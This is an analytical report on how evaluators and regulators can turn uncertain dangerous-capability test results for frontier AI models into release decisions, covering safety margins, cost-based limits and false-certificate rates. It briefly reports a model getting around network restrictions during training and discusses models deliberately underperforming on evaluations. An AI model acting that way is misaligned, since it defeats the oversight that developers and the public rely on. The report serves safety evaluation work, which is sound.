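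Anthropic released its next models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the new system card, which describes the trend as "now better modeled by a change of slope" than by a single jump. The post gives Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration as 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. This appears to be the slope ratio, since 32 of the 100 refits behind it gave a ratio of 2 or more.

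Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it did not believe the model doubled its overall pace of research. Mowshowitz correctly objects that these figures cannot rule out a doubling. Rejecting the danger null, that the ratio is at least 2, at the 5 per cent level would have required no more than about 5 of the 100 refits to reach 2. The safety null cannot be rejected either, because the interval extends well below 2, so the slope ratio alone does not settle the question.

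Mowshowitz goes further and argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. He cites a METR report, published a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is for a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in capability. He also believes the index is more accurate than its official error bars suggest, which works against his conclusion because a more precise estimate of 1.88 would be stronger evidence that the ratio is below 2.

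The day after the release, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic updated its S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) to say that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Acting on expectations is a better way to use such a measure than waiting for proof, because a slope ratio describes past progress. By the time evaluators are sure that the pace has doubled, developers have been producing new models at the faster pace for months.

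How long evaluators would have to wait to rule out a doubling of the growth rate depends on how far models scatter around the trend. Suppose the scatter is known to be 2 points, the earlier trend is 15 points a year, and a developer releases a record-setting model every three months. Evaluators fit the later line to the new models alone, so that a single jump, which raises all of them equally, does not affect its slope. If the growth rate has not changed, three new models over six months give evaluators an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the danger null that it has doubled. For the same chance, they would need five models over a year if growth is 1.5 times as fast as before, and 12 models over nearly three years if it is 1.88 times as fast.

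## Safety margins and what to do when the test is undecided

A developer cannot wait three years for a slope ratio to settle. It has to release, restrict or delay a model while the evidence is incomplete, so it needs a rule that turns an uncertain result into an action. (Where the text names no source, the calculations in this section are own arithmetic.)

### Guard bands

Inspectors of manufactured goods and pollutants face a simpler version of this problem. Suppose waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, and an inspector accepts every sample that reads below 10. A sample that reads just under 10 then has nearly a 50 per cent chance of being over the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), also known as JCGM 106, is the standard guide to such decisions and calls the inspector's rule simple acceptance.

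The usual remedy is a guard band, a gap of width w between the legal limit T and a lower acceptance limit A:

A = T − w.

Inspectors often set w to twice the standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the measurement error). If the standard uncertainty is 0.5 nanograms, they accept only samples that read 9 nanograms or less. An accepted sample then has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being over the limit, provided that errors are normally distributed and the inspector knows nothing about the sample except its reading.

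Metrologists call the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For AI models, these are the chances of issuing a false certificate and of wrongly withholding one. A guard band reduces the consumer's risk but increases the producer's risk. With a band of two standard uncertainties, an item whose true value is three standard uncertainties below the limit still fails 16 per cent of the time.

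The band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In one of OIML's examples, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent and want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. Where the limit is 100 km/h, they issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. In another example, a laboratory screens animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that some animals also produce naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory treats readings of 2.37 or more as suspect and follows them with a confirmatory test.

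The 40-run test has a guard band on each side of its 20 per cent threshold. Evaluators issue a certificate only if the model passes at most 7.5 per cent of runs, and raise an alarm only if it passes at least 32.5 per cent. With 80 runs, the lower band shrinks from 12.5 to 8.75 percentage points, so evaluators can certify a model that passes up to 11.25 per cent of runs.

OIML assumes that inspectors have corrected for all known significant systematic errors. The mercury limit applies only to the sample tested, not to the water the factory will release in six months. AI evaluators can't rely on either simplification, because weak elicitation lowers scores by an unknown amount and capability keeps growing after the test.

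### A margin for growth between tests

Suppose a developer must have stronger safeguards in place before its models reach a 50 per cent time horizon of 40 hours. Horizons double every four months, and the developer tests its best model every six months. Between two tests, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.83. If the measurement may also be too low by a factor of 2, the developer has to act when the measured horizon reaches

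40 / (2.83 × 2) ≈ 7 hours.

A model that measures 7 hours may really be at 14, and a successor could reach 40 before the next test.

People find better prompts and tools for a model after it is finished, though its horizon does not double every four months. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave room for improvements in prompts and tools or treat test results as valid only for a limited time.

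The table shows the level at which the developer has to act for other test intervals and growth rates, with the same allowance for measurement error.

| Time between tests | Horizon doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15.9 hours | 16.8 hours | 18.1 hours |
| 3 months | 10.0 hours | 11.9 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 6 months | 5.0 hours | 7.1 hours | 11.0 hours |
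| 12 months | 1.3 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.1 hours |

Frequent testing makes the threshold for acting much less sensitive to the growth rate, which is hard to estimate. A developer that tests every month can act at about 16 to 18 hours whichever column is right, while one that tests once a year has to choose between 1.3 and 6.1 hours.

The interval has to include the time needed to respond. If safeguards take two months to build after a test, the developer has to allow for eight months of growth instead of six, and act at 5 hours. Stopping a model can be far quicker. OpenAI can halt the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, but that doesn't include the time people need to notice the danger and give the order.

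Growth also comes in jumps. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. If a jump of that size happened between two tests six months apart, the developer would have needed to act at 3 hours.

A factor of 2 for measurement error is currently optimistic. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.2 times the estimate, which corresponds to a one-sided 95 per cent bound of about 3.4 times. With that factor, the developer has to act when the estimate reaches about 4 hours, and Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, would already exceed that threshold.

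Evaluators should allow for measurement error only once. They can compare either the estimate with 7 hours or the upper confidence bound with 14 hours. Comparing the upper bound with 7 hours would allow for the error twice.

### Multiplying worst cases or combining errors

A developer that allows for both weak elicitation and faster growth than expected has to act very early. The next table gives an expected factor and a worst case for each source of error. The true factor exceeds the worst case only 5 per cent of the time. The elicitation figures are invented for illustration, and the worst case for growth is a doubling every three months.

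| Source of error | Expected factor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over six months | 2.83 | 4 |
| Measurement error | 1 | 2 |
| Weak elicitation | 1.5 | 3 |

Multiplying the three worst cases gives a margin of 24, so the developer has to act at 1 hour 40 minutes. But if the errors are independent, they will rarely all be that bad at once. The expected factors still multiply, because growth and weak elicitation both push in the same direction. The uncertainty around them can be combined by adding variances on a logarithmic scale:

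margin = (product of expected factors) × exp(√Σ(ln kᵢ)²),

where kᵢ is each worst case divided by its expected factor. Here the k values are 1.41, 2 and 2. The product of expected factors is 4.24 and the exponential is 2.83, which gives a margin of 12. The developer can then wait until the measured horizon is 3 hours 20 minutes.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, a margin of 12 is too small 5 per cent of the time and a margin of 24 only 0.3 per cent of the time. If the errors are perfectly correlated, a margin of 24 is too small 5 per cent of the time. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the margin needed for the same 5 per cent rate is about 18.

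Independence is doubtful here because a new training method could speed up growth, make the evaluators' tools obsolete and carry models past the hardest tasks in the suite, all at once. Without evidence that the errors are unrelated, multiplying the worst cases is safer. In this example, doing so makes the developer act four months earlier, since the margin is twice as large and horizons double every four months.

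### What the costs imply

The 5 per cent used so far is a convention. A developer or regulator can instead derive the limit from how bad each of the two mistakes would be.

Let p be the probability that a model is at or above the threshold, given everything the evaluators know. Let D be the cost of delaying a model that is in fact below the threshold, and M the expected cost of certifying one that is not. If they certify the model, the expected cost of a mistake is pM. If they withhold the certificate, it is (1 − p)D. Certifying is cheaper when

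pM < (1 − p)D, or equivalently p < D / (D + M).

If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe model, the limit on p is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. This ignores the harm of delaying a dangerous model. If that harm is as large as the harm of delaying a safe one, the limit is D/M, which is exactly 1 per cent. The probability p is not the p-value of a test, because it also depends on how likely danger seemed before the test.

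The table below shows how the limit changes with the costs. The third column assumes that the model succeeds either 5 per cent of the time or never, and that evaluators considered both equally likely beforehand. The last column uses the half-yearly tests from the earlier example and assumes, as OIML's calculation does, that the evaluators know only the measurement.

| Cost of delay to cost of a missed danger | Certify if the probability of danger is below | Clean trials needed | Act on a 40-hour threshold at |
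|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 45 | 8.1 hours |
| 1 to 100 | 0.99% | 90 | 5.3 hours |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.10% | 135 | 3.8 hours |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 180 | 3.0 hours |

Each tenfold change in the cost ratio adds 45 clean trials. By comparison, replacing the fixed 59-trial test with the e-process added only 14.

People can disagree about the cost ratio by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a delay costs a developer 2 billion dollars and an attack aided by the model would cause 200 billion dollars in damage, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If every missed danger led to such an attack, the ratio would be 1 to 100 and the limit about 1 per cent. If only one in twenty did, the expected cost of a missed danger would be 10 billion dollars and the limit 17 per cent. These two estimates differ only in how likely someone is to misuse a dangerous model, which no capability test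 measures.

The drawbacks of caution are easier to observe. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of its models got around network restrictions during training on 20 September 2026, IT之家 reports. Delay also keeps useful tools from defenders. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

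Most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people, so a developer that chooses the ratio privately has an incentive to choose one near the top of the table. OIML treats acceptance limits as business or policy decisions that depend on the consequences of getting them wrong. For dangerous AI capabilities, the consequences for the public are a good reason for regulators to set the ratio, or at least require developers to publish theirs.

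The cost rule also shows why an undecided result should seldom lead straight to releasing or withholding the model. Suppose the model has a 3 per cent probability of being over the threshold, and a missed danger again costs 100 times as much as a delay. In units of the cost of a delay, releasing the model has an expected cost of 3 and withholding it 0.97. Releasing it with safeguards that cost 0.1 and prevent 90 per cent of the harm has an expected cost of 0.4. Running another test that costs 0.2 and gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, then acting on the result, also has an expected cost of about 0.4.

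### Rules for undecided results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has acted case by case on models that might have reached a level. In June 2025, it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer, as High in biology as a precaution. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

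In August 2026, OpenAI was undecided on whether Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. It paused some internal work and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky actions. The company also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. After gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI was right to tighten its controls before reaching a final verdict, because waiting would have delayed them by 25 days.

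In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage from training to release, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. IT之家 reports that these require stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, and that OpenAI accepts slower releases as a result.

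OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that if models deliberately underperform in tests, it will either find a way to draw out their real ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on what they would have scored. That is the right principle for any undecided result, but it requires evaluators to know how much a model is holding back.

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards when it activated them in May 2025, but it could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models. Its current policy mostly does not specify which evaluations decide such questions. This lets Anthropic respond to unanticipated evidence, as it did when it treated its research threshold as met because of what it expected from future models. But it also means outsiders cannot predict how the company will respond to a given result.

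Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to the margin for growth. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests with a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The framework's first version, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The alert therefore has to go off while a model is still at least a sixfold increase away from the critical level, or it could come too late.

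In the EU, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes a safety margin part of the decision itself. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on capability and apply a margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of:

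- improvements in capability after the assessment
- weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards or switches them off.

A developer could check its safety margin by comparing its earlier verdicts with what users later managed to do with the same models. If users regularly doubled the measured horizon within six months of release, the margin should be at least a factor of two.

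Signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, so an undecided result does not permit a release. The rule is the legal equivalent of a test whose null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. It also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. In either case, the developer must take the steps needed to make the risks acceptable, such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess them again. It must also report its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

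However, the Code gives no number for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Two developers with the same log could use margins of 3 and 24 and both claim to comply. The recitals to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains these rules, invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are insufficient, but also call for measures in proportion to the risk. Neither principle determines a number, so the margins developers use will depend largely on whether the AI Office challenges those that look too small.

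### When caution becomes routine

Some critics of precautionary rules object that a threshold loses its meaning if developers treat every model as having crossed it. Staff and customers may stop taking the label seriously, and a model that actually crosses the threshold may prompt no new response.

The margins calculated above partly support this objection. If horizons double every four months, a developer with a margin of 5.7 acts ten months before its models reach the threshold. With a margin of 24, it acts more than eighteen months before. If it has to introduce its strictest safeguards that early, it will be tempted to raise the threshold instead.

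Graded safeguards, each triggered by a specific result, reduce the problem. In the 40-hour example, the developer could start testing monthly and restrict access to the model's weights when the measured horizon reaches 7 hours. It could limit sales to vetted customers when the upper confidence bound passes 20 hours, and apply its most burdensome controls only when that bound passes 40 hours. Even the highest risk rating need not mean a complete ban. CNA reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and gave it to a small group of vetted customers.

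According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers may introduce safeguards that would be sufficient for any capability level in the range of possible results, and continue detailed testing during a limited release. This is a sound way to handle an undecided result, as long as the range extends to the upper confidence bound and includes an allowance for weak elicitation.

Another objection is that precaution can reward poor measurement. A developer that treats its model as High "to be safe" no longer has to find out whether it is. That saves money on testing, but a log too weak to rule out the High level may also be too weak to rule out the Critical one, which calls for much stricter controls. After an alarm at one level, evaluators should therefore go on to test the danger null for the next level up. The EU Code has a related requirement that a developer's risk tiers include at least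 one that the model has not reached.

When undecided results put developers at a disadvantage, on the other hand, they have a reason to measure well. If the developer in the 40-hour example reduces its measurement error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4, it can wait to act until its models reach 10 hours instead of 7, which takes two more months. For a company that releases several models a year, those two months are probably worth far more than the additional tests cost.

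Requiring developers to collect more data can prevent undecided verdicts from becoming permanent. In the earlier e-process example, with one success in 60 trials, 53 more trials without a success would be enough for a certificate. A regulator could give the developer a month to run them with the stricter safeguards in place. Since some models would stay undecided however long testing lasted, the requirement should set a maximum number of trials, after which the developer has to treat a still undecided model as over the threshold.

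## How often the tests would be wrong

A 5 per cent significance level limits how often a dangerous model passes a test. It does not tell a regulator how likely a given certificate is to be false. That also depends on how often safe models pass, and on how many of the tested models are dangerous in the first place. (Where the text names no source, the calculations in this section are own arithmetic. They assume independent, correctly scored trials unless the text says otherwise.)

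### From error rates to false certificates

A model passes the 59-trial test only if it never succeeds at the dangerous task. A dangerous model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, which is exactly the threshold, has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing. A safe model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance.

If 200 of the models are dangerous, about 10 of them pass, along with 442 of the 800 safe ones, so about 2 per cent of the certificates are false. If 800 are dangerous, 39 of them pass, along with 111 of the 200 safe ones, so 26 per cent of the certificates are false, although the test and its significance level are the same.

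In general, let d be the share of tested models that are dangerous, α the chance that a dangerous model passes and π the chance that a safe one does. Then

share of certificates that are false = dα / (dα + (1 − d)π).

| Share of models that are dangerous | 59 trials, danger null | 124 trials, danger null | 10 trials, "no alarm" under the safety null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 19.8% |
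| 50% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 49.7% |
| 80% | 26% | 19% | 79.8% |

The last column is almost the same as the first. The ten-trial test passes nearly every model, safe or unsafe, so its certificate carries almost no information. The 124-trial test has the same significance level as the 59-trial test, but a smaller share of its certificates are false because it passes more of the safe models. Higher power therefore makes certificates easier to get and more likely to be correct.

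These shares depend on how often the models in each group succeed. If the dangerous models succeed 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, the 26 per cent falls to 1.4 per cent. If the safe ones succeed 2 per cent of the time instead of 1, the 26 per cent rises to 39 per cent.

A model that fails to get a certificate is more likely to be dangerous than the average model. If 200 of the 1,000 models are dangerous, about 35 per cent of those without a certificate are dangerous, compared with 20 per cent of all models. This is a modest reason to take extra precautions after an undecided verdict.

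Evaluators cannot observe d because they don't know what the models can really do, but it probably rises as developers build more capable models. If so, certificates from a test with fixed error rates will become less trustworthy over time.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and driverless cars can use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to reason from a belief that they can only partly specify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method, though the name came later. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, and when few or no failures have been recorded, the answer depends heavily on the parts they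 made up.

The conservative method requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 50 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 per cent". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion. In this report, a model's success at a dangerous task takes the place of a software failure.

Let c be the evaluators' confidence, before the test, that the success rate is at most 1 per cent. They see n trials without a success and want to know how confident they can be that the rate is at most 5 per cent. The worst prior follows in two steps:

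1. The evaluators have to place a probability of c somewhere between 0 and 1 per cent. A clean log is least likely, and so supports this part of the prior least, if the rate is exactly 1 per cent. The chance of a clean log is then 0.99ⁿ.
2. They have to place the remaining 1 − c above 1 per cent. To do the most damage, it must lie above 5 per cent, where it counts as danger, but as close to 5 per cent as possible, where a clean log is most likely. The chance of a clean log is then almost 0.95ⁿ.

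By Bayes' rule, the evaluators' confidence is then at least

c × 0.99ⁿ / (c × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.95ⁿ).

After 59 clean trials, 0.99ⁿ is 0.553 and 0.95ⁿ is 0.0485. If c is 50 per cent, the guaranteed confidence is 0.553 / (0.553 + 0.0485), or 92 per cent. If c is 10 per cent, the guaranteed confidence falls to 0.0553 / (0.0553 + 0.0436), or 56 per cent.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1% | Guaranteed confidence after 59 clean trials that it is at most 5% | Clean trials needed for 95% |
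|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 125 |
| 50% | 92% | 72 |
| 90% | 99% | 19 |

This is another form of the formula for false certificates, with c in place of the share of safe models. The 2 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit for any group of models in which four in five have a success rate of at most 1 per cent, and the 26 per cent figure is an upper limit for any group in which one in five do, whatever the success rates of the other models.

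*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result that also covers logs with failures, and applies it to the claim that a driverless car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do. A classical test at 95 per cent confidence needs 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

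Running fewer trials is justified only if the developer has good reason to be confident in its model. A developer that is 90 per cent confident could stop after 19 clean trials, but a model at the threshold would pass a test that short 38 per cent of the time. If the developer chooses c itself, it can obtain a certificate by overstating its confidence. A regulator could instead require at least 59 trials for every model and use the Bayesian figure only to require more for doubtful ones.

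The method cannot show that the rate is at most 0.5 per cent, however many trials pass without a success, because the worst prior puts the first part of the evaluators' belief at 1 per cent. A single success can also greatly reduce the guaranteed confidence. With 93 trials, one success and c at 50 per cent, that confidence would be 90 per cent if a safe model's rate had to be exactly 1 per cent. If the rate could be as low as 0.1 per cent, the guarantee falls to 67 per cent, because such a safe model would seldom have succeeded even once. If the rate could be zero, the guarantee disappears. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require a lower limit on the failure rate.

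A prior that is the worst for one claim need not be the worst for another, so evaluators have to work out the worst case again for every claim they make. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calls this kind of conservatism relative, not absolute. Suppose that, after the 59 clean trials, the evaluators want to know how likely the model is to fail its next ten attempts. With c at 50 per cent, the worst prior now puts the other half of their belief at a rate of about 3 per cent, because a higher rate would probably have shown up in the test.

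### When more clean results lower confidence

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that clean trials, which have so far counted in the model's favour, can stop doing so once an assessor has any doubt about whether the trials are independent. The assessor might suspect that the test cases are easier than real ones, or that the scoring misses some failures. An unreliable system would then also produce a long clean log if the test could never have exposed its failures.

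Suppose the evaluators assign 50 per cent probability to a success rate of at most 1 per cent, as before, but also 5 per cent to the possibility that the model is dangerous and every trial repeats the result of the first. After 59 clean trials, the guaranteed confidence is 80 per cent instead of 92. It peaks at just over 80 per cent after about 70 trials, then falls to 34 per cent after 300. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would probably have succeeded at least once by then, so a faulty test better explains the lack of successes.

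If the 50 per cent belief is that the model cannot do the task at all, the guaranteed confidence keeps rising towards 91 per cent instead of declining. Reactor protection software can be simple enough to make the equivalent belief, that it never fails, reasonable. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that any machine-learning system for real use could be free of failures, since people find failures in them so easily. Their objection seems stronger for safeguards than for capabilities. A small model may be unable to carry out a long cyberattack, whereas a model that could do it but refuses will probably comply for someone eventually.

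Missing detail in a log can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car may make a manoeuvre. A coarse log shows that the monitor was wrong, but not whether it stopped a safe manoeuvre or allowed a dangerous one. They find that assessors who try to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log of an AI model's performance has the same gap if it records only "fail", because the model may have refused, run out of time or not known what to do. An attacker can overcome the first two.

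### Certifying several capabilities at once

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it passes a 59-trial test for each of five capabilities. As in the earlier example with ten capabilities, each test can stay at the 5 per cent level, whether or not the results are independent.

Safe models would often fail these tests. A model with a 1 per cent success rate on each of the five tasks would pass all five tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵) if the tests are independent. If one underlying skill drives all five results, it could pass up to 55 per cent of the time. With 181 trials per test and up to four successes allowed in each, the same model would pass all five 83 per cent of the time, but the tests would need 905 trials in total instead of 295.

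Requiring more passes does not necessarily make the certificates more trustworthy. A model that is dangerous in one way and safe in the other four passes all five 59-trial tests about 0.5 per cent of the time, again about an eleventh of the figure for a safe model. The extra tests reduce both chances by the same factor, so if each dangerous model has just one dangerous capability, the share of false certificates stays the same.

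A joint certificate is also more likely to be false than a single one, because any of its five parts may be wrong. If each capability independently has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, 2 per cent of single certificates are false, compared with 10 per cent of joint certificates. If the chance is four in five, 78 per cent of joint certificates are false. A dangerous model still seldom passes if the significance level is left unchanged, but a regulator should not take this to mean that a joint certificate is 95 per cent reliable.

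A single false alarm is enough to stop a release. Five independent alarm tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would raise at least one in 23 per cent of cases. To keep the total below 5 per cent, Bonferroni's correction sets each test at the 1 per cent level. With 59 trials, the alarm then goes off at eight successes instead of seven, which lowers the chance of catching a model with a 10 per cent success rate from 38 to 23 per cent.

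### Missed crossings when tests cover danger unevenly

A binomial test deals with one kind of task. Developers use many, of varying difficulty, to follow a capability as it grows. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how such a collection of tests can miss a crossing of the threshold. They make four assumptions:

- One scale is enough to rank both the danger a model poses and the danger each test can reveal.
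- At each level y of that scale, the tests have a known sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect that a model has reached it.
- The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed.
- No test ever gives a false positive, so the estimate cannot exceed the true level.

If the threshold is y\* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

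exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

The chance of a miss depends on the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. To hold that chance to 5 per cent, the total has to be about 3, the same number as in the rule of three. Sensitivity below the threshold does not affect the chance of a miss.

In the paper's first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity that appears to be 0.5 throughout, the tests miss the crossing altogether just under 10 per cent of the time. When they detect it, the model is on average 1.5 units past the threshold. With four times the sensitivity, the tests are very unlikely to miss the crossing altogether, and the average lag falls to 0.5 units.

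Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had no money left to write harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10 per cent for the better set of tests and 40 per cent for the weaker one. If the threshold is above level 6, the chance of a miss exceeds 80 per cent for both. The average lag hardly changes, because it includes only the crossings that evaluators detect. A short lag in past cases therefore does not prove that the tests work.

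If each unit were a doubling of the time horizon and doublings took four months, lags of 0.5 and 1.5 units would be two and six months. A developer could include these lags in its safety margin, but the margin cannot cover a complete miss. Only new tests above the threshold can help with that, because under the model's assumptions, rerunning the same tests gives the same results.

Bova and colleagues also argue that competition reduces spending on harder tests just as those tests become necessary, and they recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. Their numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not estimates. They looked at reports from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and concluded that such results are hard to translate into a sensitivity. Because their model assumes no false positives, it cannot be used to compare missed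 dangers with false alarms.

### The most that a clean benchmark can show

Kaur puts the effect of a clean result into a closed formula. Take two hypotheses, a dangerous rate p of harmful output and an acceptable rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. After n clean prompts, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

With p at 5 per cent, r at 0.2 and n at 59, Λ is 0.088. Multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by this gives about 0.35 to 1, or a probability of 26 per cent, as in the first example.

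Kaur calls the largest shift that a single result can produce the "evidential ceiling" of a test. Relabelling or reprocessing the results cannot raise it. A clean test of n prompts can multiply the odds by τ or less only if the dangerous rate is above roughly

−ln τ / (n(1 − r)).

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the dangerous one (r = 0.5), reducing the odds tenfold requires a dangerous rate of at least 0.9 per cent. The next table gives the number of clean prompts Kaur calculates for larger and smaller shifts at the same r.

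| Reduction in the odds of danger | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur also uses the formula to argue that a clean run, with no harmful outputs, can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At a dangerous rate of 1 per cent, a clean run of AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results are evidence of safety. A dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs on average, so one is still fewer than expected. The clean run lowers the odds of danger about 14-fold, and the run with one harmful output lowers them about 7-fold. At a dangerous rate of 0.1 per cent, a clean run is still evidence of safety, but one harmful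 output is evidence of danger and is the stronger evidence of the two.

Kaur then compares eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5 per cent at a dangerous rate of 1 per cent, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1 per cent. At the lower rate, a dangerous model would get through StrongREJECT (313 prompts) without a failure 73 per cent of the time, and through SafetyBench, the largest suite (2,100 prompts), 12 per cent of the time.

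The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model gives harmful output 1 per cent of the time and another half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15 per cent for XSTest to 59 per cent for SafetyBench. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Developers who report that a new model is "safer than the last" therefore often need more data than those who claim only that its rate of harmful output is below a limit.

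Kaur assumes the same rates of harm for every suite, so the comparison reflects only the number of prompts in each, not its history. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same sort of claim.

### When the test's assumptions fail

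These error rates follow from a test's design if its assumptions hold. Faulty assumptions cause further errors, which can be much more common. The next table shows the 59-trial test when dangerous models can succeed in 5 per cent of trials and safe ones in 1 per cent, but the log misses some of those successes.

| What goes wrong | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes | False certificates if 20% of models are dangerous | False certificates if 80% are dangerous |
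|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 55% | 2.1% | 26% |
| The grader misses 40% of successes | 17% | 70% | 5.6% | 49% |
| Weak elicitation halves the success rate | 22% | 74% | 7.0% | 55% |
| Both | 41% | 84% | 11% | 66% |
| The grader misses 82% of successes | 59% | 90% | 14% | 72% |

The last row uses the lowest sensitivity that graders showed on long web-browsing runs. The other values are invented, and none is a measured error rate for a test of dangerous capabilities. In these examples, two ordinary faults together raise the share of false certificates from 2 to 11 per cent, while using the 124-trial test instead of the 59-trial one lowers it by less than a percentage point.

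Audits of ordinary benchmarks disagree about how common scoring faults are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major faults in 21 of 500 SWE-bench tasks, or 4 per cent. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, which may be the same set, found serious faults in about four times as many tasks, although its engineers looked at only 138. For SWE-Bench Pro, the automated audit found major faults in 12 per cent of tasks and minor ones in another 19 per cent, which together come close to OpenAI's estimate that about 30 per cent were broken. On MedChain, a set of medical tasks, the automated audit found major faults in 411 of the 500 tasks it checked.

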